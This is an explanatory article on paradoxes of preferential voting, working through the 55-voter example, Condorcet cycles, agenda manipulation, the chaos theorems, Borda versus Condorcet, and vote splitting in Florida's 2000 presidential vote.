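# Paradoxes of preferential voting, from the Condorcet cycle to the failures of instant runoff

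## How can the same ballots produce different winners?

Preferential voting is any form of voting in which people rank the candidates instead of marking one name. Australians use it to elect their House of Representatives, some American cities use it to fill local offices, and many professional societies use it to choose their officers. A ranking holds more information than a single mark, since two voters with the same favorite can show that they disagree about the other candidates. But there are several reasonable ways to count rankings, and they sometimes produce different winners from the same ballots. The paradoxes of preferential voting are the cases in which this happens, or in which a single counting rule gives a result that looks wrong.

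This difficulty does not arise with only two candidates, because each voter picks one and whoever has more than half the votes wins. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that meets three conditions, which Malkevitch (2022) explains in *Making Voting Equitable*: the result does not depend on which voter cast which ballot, it does not depend on the candidates' names, and extra support can only help a candidate, with one extra vote being enough to break a tie. Ellenberg (2014) observes in *How Not to Be Wrong* that majority rule works best with two options, and that with more than two, the majority's preferences can contradict one another.

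### The ballots

Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, treat a voting procedure as a type of ballot together with a rule for counting it. If the ballots stay the same, any change of winner must come from the rule. Theorists call the full list of voters' rankings in one election a profile. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) opens with a small one, in which two voters rank a above b and a third ranks b above a. The profile below has five candidates and 55 voters, who fall into six groups.

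| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

The origin of these ballots is uncertain. The University of Pennsylvania's *Paulos' Hypothetical 1992 Primary Election* credits the mathematician John Allen Paulos with a version in which 55 delegates from an imaginary state choose among the Democrats then running for president, Paul Tsongas (A), Bill Clinton (B), Jerry Brown (C), Bob Kerrey (D) and Tom Harkin (E). The Deseret News carried that version in March 1992 in *which demo won depends on method*. Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York, put the 55-voter election to students in *Who Should Win This Election* (1999), and his longer treatment of 2022 names no inventor. He is a plausible but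 unconfirmed source, because he was writing school material on the subject well before Paulos's primary, including *The mathematical theory of elections* (1985), with Gary Froelich.

### Five rules, five winners

Plurality counts only first choices and elects the candidate with the most. Britain elects the House of Commons this way. Here A has 18 first choices, B has 12, C has 10, D has 9 and E has 6, so A wins with 33 percent of the vote.

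Winning with a minority of the votes is common. Discover's *May the Best Man Lose* mentions Bill Clinton, who won the presidency with 43 percent, and Jesse Ventura, who became governor of Minnesota with 37 percent. A's victory is odd because the other 37 voters all ranked A last, as the last column of the table shows. The mathematician Donald Saari complains in the same article that plurality can elect someone whom almost two thirds of the voters despise. Two thirds is the limit with three candidates, because the winner needs more than a third of the first choices. With five candidates, the winner needs only a little over a fifth, so nearly four fifths of the electorate could rank that person last.

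A common remedy is the two-round runoff, which France uses to choose its president. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal 2010) describes the usual version, in which the leader of the first round wins at once with a large enough share, usually at least 40 percent. Otherwise the top two meet in a second round. A has only 33 percent, so A faces B. If nobody changes their mind, B keeps 12 voters, picks up all 25 whose favorites were eliminated, because they all rank B above A, and wins by 37 to 18.

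Any other opponent would have beaten A by the same score, since every voter outside A's 18 ranks A last. Under this rule, whoever finished second in the first round would therefore win, and B finished second with 12 first choices to C's 10.

Instant runoff, or IRV, chooses A's opponent more gradually. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, here 28, IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on it. It then counts again.

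| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 | E goes out |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | – | D goes out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | – | – | B goes out |
| 4 | 18 | – | 37 | – | – | C wins |

E is eliminated first, and four of E's six ballots pass to B and two to C. D is now lowest, and all nine of D's ballots rank C second, which lifts C from 12 to 21, ahead of both A and B. B is eliminated next with 16. Twelve of those ballots rank E and D next, and the other four rank D next, but E and D are already out, so all 16 pass to C. The final count is again 37 to 18 against A, but this time C wins.

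Instant-runoff voting (IRV) is the single-winner case of the single transferable vote, which Carl Andrae in Denmark (1855) and Thomas Hare in England (1857) proposed independently. It is also called the alternative vote, the Hare method and, in the United States, ranked-choice voting. The labels can mislead because the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*, a column on this same 55-voter election, uses "instant run-off" for the top-two rule and "sequential run-off" for IRV.

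All three rules so far work from first choices, even if IRV keeps revising who has them. The Borda count uses every position. A candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot, so with five candidates a first place is worth 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0. The totals come out as follows:

- A: 18×4 = 72
- B: 12×4 + 10×3 + 9×1 + 4×3 + 2×1 = 101
- C: 18×1 + 12×1 + 10×4 + 9×3 + 4×1 + 2×3 = 107
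- D: 18×3 + 12×2 + 10×1 + 9×4 + 4×2 + 2×2 = 136
- E: 18×2 + 12×3 + 10×2 + 9×2 + 4×4 + 2×4 = 134

Each ballot awards 10 points, 550 in all, and the five totals add up to that. D wins by two points over E, and A comes last by a long way.

Pairwise majority compares each pair of candidates to see which one more voters rank higher. Each cell in the table gives the number of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate.

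| | over A | over B | over C | over D | over E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

E beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. A candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival taken one at a time is a Condorcet winner, and E is one. A candidate who loses to each rival taken one at a time is a Condorcet loser, and that is A, the plurality winner. (Malkevitch prints the score between E and D as 37 to 18, which is a slip. Wallis (2014), in *The Mathematics of Elections and Voting*, works through the same ballots with every group doubled and gets 56 to 54.)

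Theorists call a rule Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This example proves that plurality, the two-round runoff, IRV and the Borda count are not Condorcet-consistent, because none of them elects E, the Condorcet winner.

So the same ballots can make any of the candidates the winner, depending on the rule. Paulos has each campaign give a principled reason for the method that favors it. The Tsongas camp argues for counting first choices, the Clinton camp for a runoff, and the Brown camp for repeatedly eliminating the weakest candidate. Wallis concludes that whoever picks the voting method may also be picking the winner.

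The ballots are contrived. Malkevitch uses them to rule out any general theorem that, for example, the runoff winner must also be the Borda winner. They are not evidence of how often different methods would pick different winners in real elections.

### Borda against Condorcet

In this example, the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order, E over D over C over B over A. The plurality order is the reverse, A, B, C, D, E. In other profiles, the head-to-head majorities can form a cycle, so that no Condorcet winner exists.

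In 1770, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda read a paper on election by ballot to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, arguing that plurality could misrepresent what the voters thought. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, dates the central place of mathematics in the study of voting from that year, when Borda challenged the way the Academy elected its new members. Candidate A is the kind of winner Borda had in mind, and theorists still call the election of a Condorcet loser the Borda paradox.

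Borda's own remedy, the Borda count, cannot elect a Condorcet loser. Each row total in the table of pairs is a candidate's Borda score, because a candidate's points are the sum of its votes in all its head-to-head contests. The average score here is 550 divided by 5, or 110. A Condorcet loser gets less than half of the 55 votes in each of its four contests, so its total must be below 110, and some other candidate must finish above it. The two runoff rules cannot elect a Condorcet loser either, because their winner has to beat at least one opponent in the final.

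By the same arithmetic, a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, but not always the highest. The Marquis de Condorcet, a member of the same Academy as Borda, disagreed with him about who should win in such cases. In a work of 1785, he held that a candidate who defeats every other in a two-way comparison, whom he called the majority candidate, ought to win. He was much less clear about what should happen when no such candidate exists. Later Condorcet-consistent rules differ mostly in how they choose a winner in that situation.

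In the 55-voter example, the dispute is between D and E. More voters prefer E, but D gets more points. On any one ballot, the difference between their points is the number of places between them. D gains 36 points on E from the 27 voters who prefer D, of whom 18 rank D one place above E and nine rank D two places above. E gains 34 points on D from the 28 who prefer E, of whom 22 rank E one place above D and six rank E two places above. D's two-point lead comes from the nine voters who rank D above E with C in between.

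A defender of Borda can argue that a gap of two places is at least a rough sign of a stronger preference, and that a rule that takes account of it uses more of the information on the ballots. The count also has a simple meaning as the average number of candidates ranked below a given candidate, which is 2.47 for D and 2.44 for E.

A ranking does not record how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Malkevitch shows this with a ballot on which each voter divides 100 points among the candidates. Two voters can rank the candidates identically and still divide their points very differently. One of the nine D voters might think D, C and E nearly equal, and another might find E intolerable, but the Borda count scores both ballots the same. The nine ballots do show an opinion about C, but it is hard to see why that should settle the choice between D and E. If D wins, 28 of the 55 voters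 would rather have had E, and that comparison requires no assumption about how strong anyone's preference is.

This makes E's case slightly better on these ballots. If one voter who ranks E just above D swapped the two, D would win the head-to-head contest 28 to 27. If instead one voter who ranks D just above E did so, the Borda totals would tie at 135.

Two less familiar rules also choose E. Coombs' method works like IRV but removes the candidate with the most last places, starting with A. Medial voting gives a candidate one point for every ballot that ranks it in the middle position or higher, and E gets all 55 possible points because every voter ranks it in the top three. But only six voters rank E first. Someone who thinks a winner needs a committed following will accept IRV's removal of E in the first round, and nothing in the ballots can prove that view wrong.

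### What counts as a paradox

That last disagreement affects what counts as a paradox. Dan Felsenthal, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, defines a voting paradox as "an undesirable outcome that a voting procedure may produce" and that at least some people find surprising or counter-intuitive at first glance. The definition rightly leaves room for dispute. A voter who believes that only first choices should count would find A's election neither undesirable nor surprising. Calling it a paradox assumes that the 37 last-place rankings should also have counted.

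Felsenthal lists 14 paradoxes and sorts them into two types. In a simple paradox, a rule produces a strange outcome from a single set of ballots. Three of his six simple paradoxes occur together when plurality elects A. The rule passes over the Condorcet winner, elects the Condorcet loser, and elects a candidate whom an absolute majority ranks last. Only the first occurs when B, C or D wins. The other three do not occur in this example because no candidate has a majority of first choices, no winner is ranked below the same rival by every voter, and the majority preferences do not form a cycle.

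A conditional paradox occurs when one thing about an election changes, everything else stays the same, and the outcome moves in a direction that makes no sense. The Borda count produces one on these ballots. Suppose C, who finished third, withdraws, and every voter ranks the remaining four candidates in the same order as before. A first place is now worth 3 points, and the totals become E 98, D 93, B 85 and A 54. D, who won when C was running, now loses to E, although no voter has changed their mind about D and E.

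If the authorities publish the rankings, anyone can check them for a simple paradox. Finding a conditional paradox also requires a hypothetical second count, with a candidate removed or some ballots changed.

The simple kinds include majority cycles, in which the majority preferences form a circle, and center squeeze, in which a broadly acceptable candidate with few first choices is eliminated early. The conditional kinds include spoilers, which are losing candidates like C whose presence changes who wins, and monotonicity failures, in which extra support makes a winner lose. They also include the no-show paradox, in which some voters would have done better by staying home, and the reinforcement paradox, in which a candidate wins every district but loses the combined count.

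## How can majorities of consistent voters contradict themselves?

The head-to-head majorities in the 55-voter example form a consistent order, with E at the top and A at the bottom. But majorities can fail to form a consistent order even with just three voters and three options.

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. Theorists call this a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle after Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

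Anyone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would seem confused, but none of these voters has those preferences. The puzzle comes from treating "the majority" as one group of people. There are three majorities here, each a different pair of voters, and nobody belongs to all three. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that every cycle needs at least three majorities, with no voter belonging to all of them. A voter who did would have to hold the cyclical preference personally.

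Any two majorities, however, must share at least one voter, because each contains more than half of the electorate. A voter in both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C must rank the options ABC. Likewise, the other two overlaps must contain a voter who ranks them BCA and a voter who ranks them CAB. So a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, in an electorate of any size, requires at least one voter with each of the three rankings in the table.

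### Any pattern can occur

With more options, the head-to-head results can form much more complicated patterns. Mathematicians call a set of results with a winner for every pair a tournament, because it looks like the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that consistent voters can produce every possible tournament. Whichever option you pick as the winner of each pair, some electorate of consistent voters will have exactly those majorities.

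His proof builds the electorate from two voters for each pair of options. Suppose there are four options and A must beat B. One voter ranks the four ABCD and the other ranks them DCAB. Both put A above B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The proof adds two voters in the same way for each of the other five pairs. In any contest between two options, ten of the 12 voters split evenly, and the two added for that pair decide it. With n options, this method needs n(n − 1) voters. For the cycle in the table above, it gives the ballots ABC and CAB, then BCA and ABC, then CAB and BCA, which are Condorcet's three ballots, each appearing twice.

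Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, showed that any set of head-to-head results can occur with any ranking of the candidates by first-choice votes. That ranking alone therefore does not rule out any pattern of majorities.

McGarvey's electorates are very finely balanced. With ten options, he needs 90 voters, and every contest ends 46 to 44. His theorem concerns what is possible and gives no evidence that real voters' preferences are distributed this way.

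The recipe also uses more voters than necessary. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) traces the later improvements. In 1959 Richard Stearns reduced the number to n + 2, and in 1964 Paul Erdős and Leo Moser showed that for long lists of options the number needed grows only as fast as n divided by its logarithm. Still, no committee of fixed size can produce every pattern, because k voters can fill in their ballots in only (n!)^k ways, which for large enough n is fewer than the 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns.

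Small committees cannot produce every pattern of majority preferences once there are enough options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) recount in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options but not every pattern on eight. In a companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), they show that five voters can produce every pattern on 12 options but not every pattern on 22, so the exact limit for five voters lies somewhere between. The patterns they found to be impossible are almost perfectly balanced, with each option winning about half of its contests. These limits do not protect a small committee from ordinary cycles, since three voters are enough to produce a cycle among three options.

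### The power to set the agenda

Committees and legislatures usually vote on two options, keep the winner and put it against the next, so they rarely compare every pair. The order of these votes is called the agenda. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the agenda decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
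| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

*Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) notes that the option that enters last always wins. A chair who knows the members' rankings can therefore obtain any of the three results by choosing the order. The chair would lose this power if there were a Condorcet winner, because that option would win from any position on the agenda.

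All this assumes that members vote for the option they prefer at each stage, but they may look ahead instead. Under the agenda in the top row, voter 1, who ranks the options ABC, can see that A will lose to C, voter 1's last choice, in the second round. By voting for B in the first round, voter 1 gives B a 2-to-1 win over A, and B then beats C. If all the members look ahead, each agenda elects the option that would have lost the first vote under straightforward voting. The chair can therefore still choose the winner by working out how the members will vote.

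An agenda can even lead to an option that every voter likes less than another one. In Miller's example, three voters rank four options ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, so all three prefer C to D. If the chair starts with C against B, B wins. B then loses to A, and A loses to D. Each vote is 2 to 1, and the committee ends up with D.

### Policies with several dimensions

The examples so far have a short list of options, but many political choices, such as how much to tax and how much to spend on defense, have a continuous range. Theorists represent each possible policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that majority rule in such a space is extremely unstable if each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever policy is closer to it.

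*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) shows that much weaker assumptions are enough. Each voter's preferences must be representable by a continuous function, so that they do not jump between nearly identical policies, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. The cycle then generally covers almost the whole policy space. From almost any policy, a series of proposals, each beating the previous one by a majority, can lead to almost any other policy. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions.

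Norman Schofield proved a related result in 1978 for voters with smooth preferences, meaning those represented by a differentiable function. He gave conditions under which the proposals can form a continuous path, so that the group moves across the space in tiny steps instead of large jumps. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs. Together, these results are known as the chaos theorems.

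Geometry shows why stable policies are rare when policies vary along two dimensions. Suppose each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it, and draw a straight line through the current policy. If more than half of the voters' ideal points lie on one side of the line, a small step straight toward that side brings the policy closer to all of those points, so those voters will support the change. The current policy is stable only if no line through it leaves a majority on one side. For three voters whose ideal points form a triangle, no such policy exists. With more voters, one exists only by coincidence.

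For example, Ann, Ben and Cal start with equal shares of 90 dollars. They decide by majority vote how to divide the money, each cares only about their own share, and a proposal may leave some of it undistributed.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cal | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 20 | Ben and Cal |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 25 | Ann and Cal |

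Three votes have left everyone worse off than at the start. McKelvey concluded more generally that a suitable agenda can usually lead even to policies that every voter likes less than some other available policy.

The theorems show that a path exists, but they do not predict that politics will follow it. For that to happen, somebody must control which proposals come up and in what order, and the voters must choose between each pair of proposals without thinking about the next vote. Ann, Ben and Cal would vote unanimously to return to the equal division if anyone were free to propose it. Many legislatures also hold a final vote between a bill and the existing law, and a bill that everyone likes less than the existing law would fail there. Still, when several issues are open at once, the voters' preferences alone do not settle the outcome, which usually depends on the rules about who may propose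 what.

### What rules cycles out

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle if the voters' preferences are single-peaked along one dimension. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines preferences as single-peaked if the options can be put in some order, the same for everyone, so that a graph of each voter's preferences changes direction at most once, from up to down. The usual example is a scale from left to right, on which each voter has a favorite position and likes the options less and less as they get further from it in either direction.

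Black's result is known as the median voter theorem. To prove it, suppose an odd number of voters are lined up in the order of their favorites, and let M be the middle voter's favorite. Every voter whose favorite is M or lies to its right prefers M to any option on its left, because that voter's graph is still rising between that option and M. These voters include the middle voter and everyone to the right in the line, so they are more than half of the total. The same argument works for any option to the right of M, so M beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner.

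The voters' preferences must all be single-peaked on the same scale. Each of Condorcet's three voters has single-peaked preferences on some scale, but no one scale works for all three. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, because their preference would have to fall and then rise again along the scale. Yet whichever option we put in the middle, one of Condorcet's voters ranks it last.

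The economist Amartya Sen generalized this idea in 1966 with a condition called value restriction. For voters who rank all the options without ties, it requires every group of three options to include one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy the condition because nobody ranks the middle option last. Voters can also satisfy it if everyone ranks a certain candidate either first or last of the three, as may happen with a very divisive politician.

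If the number of voters is odd, so that no contest ends in a tie, value restriction rules out cycles. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs at least one voter with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. In those three rankings, every option comes first once, second once and last once, which value restriction forbids. A cycle in the opposite direction needs ACB, CBA and BAC, which it forbids for the same reason. Longer cycles always contain a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

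Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With A and B removed from the ballots in the 55-voter example, the voters rank the other three candidates as follows.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| DEC | 18 |
| EDC | 16 |
| CED | 10 |
| DCE | 9 |
| ECD | 2 |

Each candidate is first on some ballots, second on others and last on others, so the voters' preferences are neither single-peaked nor value-restricted. The ballots include all three rankings needed for a cycle in which E beats D, D beats C and C beats E. But there is no cycle, because E beats C by 36 to 19. Whether a cycle occurs depends on how many voters hold each ranking as well as which rankings are present.

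A majority is fairly unlikely to contradict itself when voters disagree along a single scale, even strongly. Contradiction becomes more likely when they also disagree on what the choice is about. Preferences over the size of a budget may well be single-peaked, but preferences over who should get the money usually are not.

### Does the people's will mean anything?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used this theory to argue against populism, by which he meant the belief that elections reveal what the people want and that governments should carry it out. Felsenthal and Nurmi (2018), in *Voting Procedures for Electing a Single Candidate*, summarize his three reasons for thinking that "the will of the people" has no clear meaning. Voters may misstate their preferences for tactical reasons, so nobody can be sure what opinions the ballots contain.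 Majorities may also cycle, and reasonable rules may pick different winners from the same opinions. Riker still saw a more modest purpose for elections, which he called liberal, in letting voters remove officials they dislike.

The 55-voter example shows that reasonable rules can disagree. Felsenthal and Nurmi give a possible real case, the German parliament's vote in June 1991 to move the seat of government from Bonn to Berlin. An analysis of the members' preferences suggests that Berlin was the Condorcet winner but that plurality or the Borda count would have chosen Bonn. They call the example somewhat conjectural, since nobody has the members' complete rankings. But the fact that rules can disagree does not make every result arbitrary. If 60 percent of the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins under plurality, both kinds of runoff and every Condorcet-consistent rule.

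Cycles are a more serious problem for the populist. In Condorcet's example, the question of which option the majority wants has no answer. Even with a cycle, though, majorities often rule out many options. Suppose ten candidates run and three of them form a cycle, but each of the three beats all of the other seven. Majorities then reject the seven, even though they don't settle on one of the three. Miller calls the three the top cycle, the smallest set of options that all beat everything outside it.

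Riker could answer that, according to McKelvey, the top cycle may include nearly every available policy. Even then, majority preferences can exclude some options. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y and everything that Y beats. In Miller's example with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, all four options are in the top cycle, but C covers D because C beats both D and A, the only option that D beats. Majority preferences therefore give a good reason not to choose D, even though they don't settle the choice among A, B and C.

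The political scientist Gerry Mackie made a more historical reply in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Riker had supported his theory with cases from American politics in which he believed majorities had cycled. Mackie reexamined these cases and argued that the evidence for the cycles was poor. One was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846. President James Polk had asked Congress for money to negotiate with Mexico, and Representative David Wilmot proposed an amendment to ban slavery in any territory acquired as a result. The possible outcomes were the money with the ban, the money without it, and no money. Riker estimated how each faction in the House of Representatives ranked these outcomes and concluded that the majorities formed a cycle, but Mackie rejected that reconstruction.

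The House adopted Wilmot's amendment and then passed the amended bill. At face value, the money with the ban beat both the money without it and no money at all, which would make it the Condorcet winner. There was a cycle only if enough members voted against their real preferences to change the result of at least one of those votes. Some opponents of the war with Mexico may have preferred to give Polk nothing but voted for the amended bill to be seen supporting the ban. The case for a cycle depends on this guess about their motives.

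Riker's point about tactical voting weakens his own evidence. If votes are a poor guide to what people want, they are also a poor guide to whether their collective preferences form a cycle. Felsenthal and Nurmi note that parliaments do not report their members' full rankings, so researchers have to infer them from votes on pairs of options. A cycle that appears only in these inferred rankings should not carry much weight.

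Mackie can answer Riker without disputing the mathematics. Cycles are possible, and some groups have no majority will on some questions. But Riker has to show that this is so common, or so hard to detect, that we can never speak of a majority will. Where voters rank the candidates and officials publish the ballots, anyone can look for a cycle among the stated preferences, and in large elections researchers seldom find one. Riker is most persuasive about legislatures, where several issues are often open at once, a few people control the agenda and nobody records the full rankings.

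### Should cyclic ballots cancel out?

Riker and Mackie disagree about how much cycles matter, but both treat the head-to-head majorities as what needs explaining. Saari thinks counting by pairs is at fault. In the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so the three ballots together treat the options alike. In his view, they should cancel to a tie and have no effect on the result of a larger election. The Borda count treats them this way, because each option gets three points from the set. Pairwise counting instead records three victories of 2 to 1.

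Saari attributes the contradiction to pairwise counting, which loses the information that each voter is consistent. If two confused voters each preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third preferred the opposite in every case, they would produce the same three results of 2 to 1. Someone who sees only the pairwise totals cannot tell this irrational group from Condorcet's rational one.

One of his examples has 42 voters. The right-hand column shows what remains after removing 11 complete sets of ABC, BCA and CAB.

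| Ranking | Voters | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 14 | 3 |
| BCA | 11 | 0 |
| CAB | 11 | 0 |
| ACB | 3 | 3 |
| BAC | 3 | 3 |

Before the removal, A beats B by 28 to 14, B beats C by 28 to 14, and C beats A by 22 to 20. Afterwards, A beats B by 6 to 3 and C by 9 to 0, and B beats C by 6 to 3, so there is no longer a cycle. The Borda count ranks the candidates A, B, C both before and after.

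In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, William Zwicker (1991) found that even a single ballot contains a cyclical part. The ballot ABC adds 1 to A's margin over B, 1 to B's margin over C and −1 to C's margin over A. These can be split into a cyclical part, which is 1/3 for each of the three, and a remainder of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The remainder is proportional to the differences in Borda points, since A is one place above B and two places above C. On one ballot, the remainder always prevents a cycle. When we add many ballots together, the remainders may largely cancel while the cyclical parts build up, and then a majority cycle appears.

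For Saari's 42 voters, the margins around the cycle are 14, 14 and 2, which add up to 30, so the cyclical part is 10 for each pair. In the contest between C and A, the cyclical part favors C by 10 and the remainder favors A by 8, so C wins by only 2.

This is a convincing account of where cycles come from. It also gives a sensible way to choose when a cycle occurs, since the pairwise majorities produce no winner and the Borda order at least has a clear reason behind it. But Saari goes further, arguing that whenever the Borda count and the pairwise vote disagree, the pairwise vote is at fault, and that we should be suspicious of a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle.

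We can test that claim on candidates C, D and E from the 55-voter example. E is the Condorcet winner and beats D by 28 to 27. The ballots contain nine complete sets of EDC, DCE and CED. Saari's method removes these sets, which leaves 28 voters and reverses the result, so that D beats E by 18 to 10.

But of the 27 voters we removed, eighteen prefer E to D and nine prefer D to E. Their ballots are symmetrical only when all three candidates are considered together, and if C withdrew, there would be no sets of three left to cancel. Saari's cancellation is a reasonable way to break a cycle, but using it to overrule a Condorcet winner has the same weakness as the Borda count, because opinions about C then settle the choice between D and E.

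## How can a losing candidate decide who wins?

In the 55-voter example, the Borda count elects D instead of E only because C is also running. Plurality has the same weakness to a worse degree, and Borda based his case against plurality on it. His memoir, which the Academy printed in 1784, includes this election among three candidates.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
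| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has 8 first choices, B has 7 and C has 6, so plurality elects A. But 13 of the 21 voters rank A last, so A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8 and is the Condorcet loser. C also beats B by 13 to 8, with the support of the seven ACB voters and the six CBA voters, so C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices.

Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. His own count gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places instead of 2, 1 and 0. C gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, the reverse of the plurality order. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, notes that Borda never mentioned that C beat both rivals. Borda used the head-to-head results to show that A should lose, and the points to show that C should win.

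The ballots in the table come from the memoir itself, but other versions of the example exist. The Academy's summary, printed in front of the memoir, has all eight of A's supporters rank C second. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, credit Borda with a version in which all eight rank B second, which makes B the Condorcet winner. All three versions have the same first-choice totals, 8, 7 and 6. This supports Borda's complaint, because someone who knew only those totals could not tell whether B or C was the stronger candidate.

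### What a second place is worth

Plurality gives one point for a first place and none for a second or third. Suppose a second place is instead worth a fraction s of a point. On Borda's ballots, A then gets 8 points, B gets 7 + 7s and C gets 6 + 14s. All three tie when s is one seventh. A wins if s is smaller, and C wins if it is larger.

On these ballots, even a small reward for second places stops A from winning, but other ballots need a larger one. A scoring rule is any rule that adds up points for positions, and Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. With three candidates, s must be exactly one half to guarantee this.

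Too large a reward for second place causes the opposite mistake. Suppose ten voters rank three candidates YXZ, ten rank them ZXY and one ranks them YZX. X loses to each rival by 11 to 10. But if a first place is worth 1 point and a second place 0.6, X wins with 12 points to Y's 11 and Z's 10.6, because 20 voters put X second.

On average, a scoring rule becomes less likely to elect a Condorcet loser as s approaches one half. Doi and Nakamura cite a calculation for 101 voters and three candidates in which plurality elects the Condorcet loser, if there is one, 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent when s is 0.4. But they also prove that, for any two scoring rules other than the Borda count, each elects a Condorcet loser on some sets of ballots where the other does not.

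Borda also worked out what share of first choices guarantees that a plurality winner also wins on points. Suppose a fraction y of the voters rank A first among m candidates. In the worst case for A, all the other voters rank a rival, B, first and A last, while A's supporters all rank B second. If last place is worth nothing, A averages (m − 1)y points per voter and B averages (m − 1) − y. A is ahead only if y is greater than (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and three quarters with four. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, A must be every voter's first choice to be certain of winning. Borda remarked that this might justify how "a nation of the North" elected its king, which the Academy's summary identifies as Poland's rule of unanimity.

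He meant this as a criticism of plurality, but it also exposes a problem with his own method. Suppose 60 voters rank the candidates ABC and 40 rank them BCA. A has a majority of first choices and beats both rivals head to head, yet the Borda count elects B by 140 points to 120. Plurality elects A, which seems to be the right result.

### Vote splitting

A wins Borda's 21-voter election because the 13 voters who prefer both B and C to A divide their votes between B and C. This is called vote splitting. If B withdrew, C would beat A by 13 to 8, and if C withdrew, B would beat A by the same score.

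B and C are therefore both spoilers. People usually apply the word, often with some blame, to whichever of the two got fewer votes. On these ballots that would be C, whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

Plurality ballots don't record second choices, so showing that a candidate was a spoiler requires other evidence. The 2000 presidential election in Florida, which decided who became president, is an unusually well-studied case. The official count in the FEC's *Federal Elections 2000* gives the Republican George W. Bush 2,912,790 votes and the Democrat Al Gore 2,912,253, a difference of 537. Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488.

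Many Democrats thought Nader had obviously cost Gore the presidency. In *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, Herron and Lewis (2006) tested this with electronic records of nearly three million punch-card ballots from ten Florida counties. Each record shows all of one anonymous voter's choices, from president down to local offices and ballot measures. More than 48,000 of the records came from Nader voters.

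The researchers used each voter's choices in the other contests to place that voter on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They then assumed that Nader voters at each point on the scale would have split between Bush and Gore in the same proportions as the other voters there. A second method, which did not assume a single scale, gave very similar results.

They estimated that at most 60 percent of Nader's Florida voters would have chosen Gore and at least 40 percent Bush. Nader's supporters were much less loyal to the Democrats than his reputation as a left-wing candidate suggests. Every ballot included three other contests between Democrats and Republicans. Only 18 percent of Nader's voters chose the Democrat in all three, and 15 percent chose the Republican in all three. Among Gore's voters, 58 percent chose the Democrat every time.

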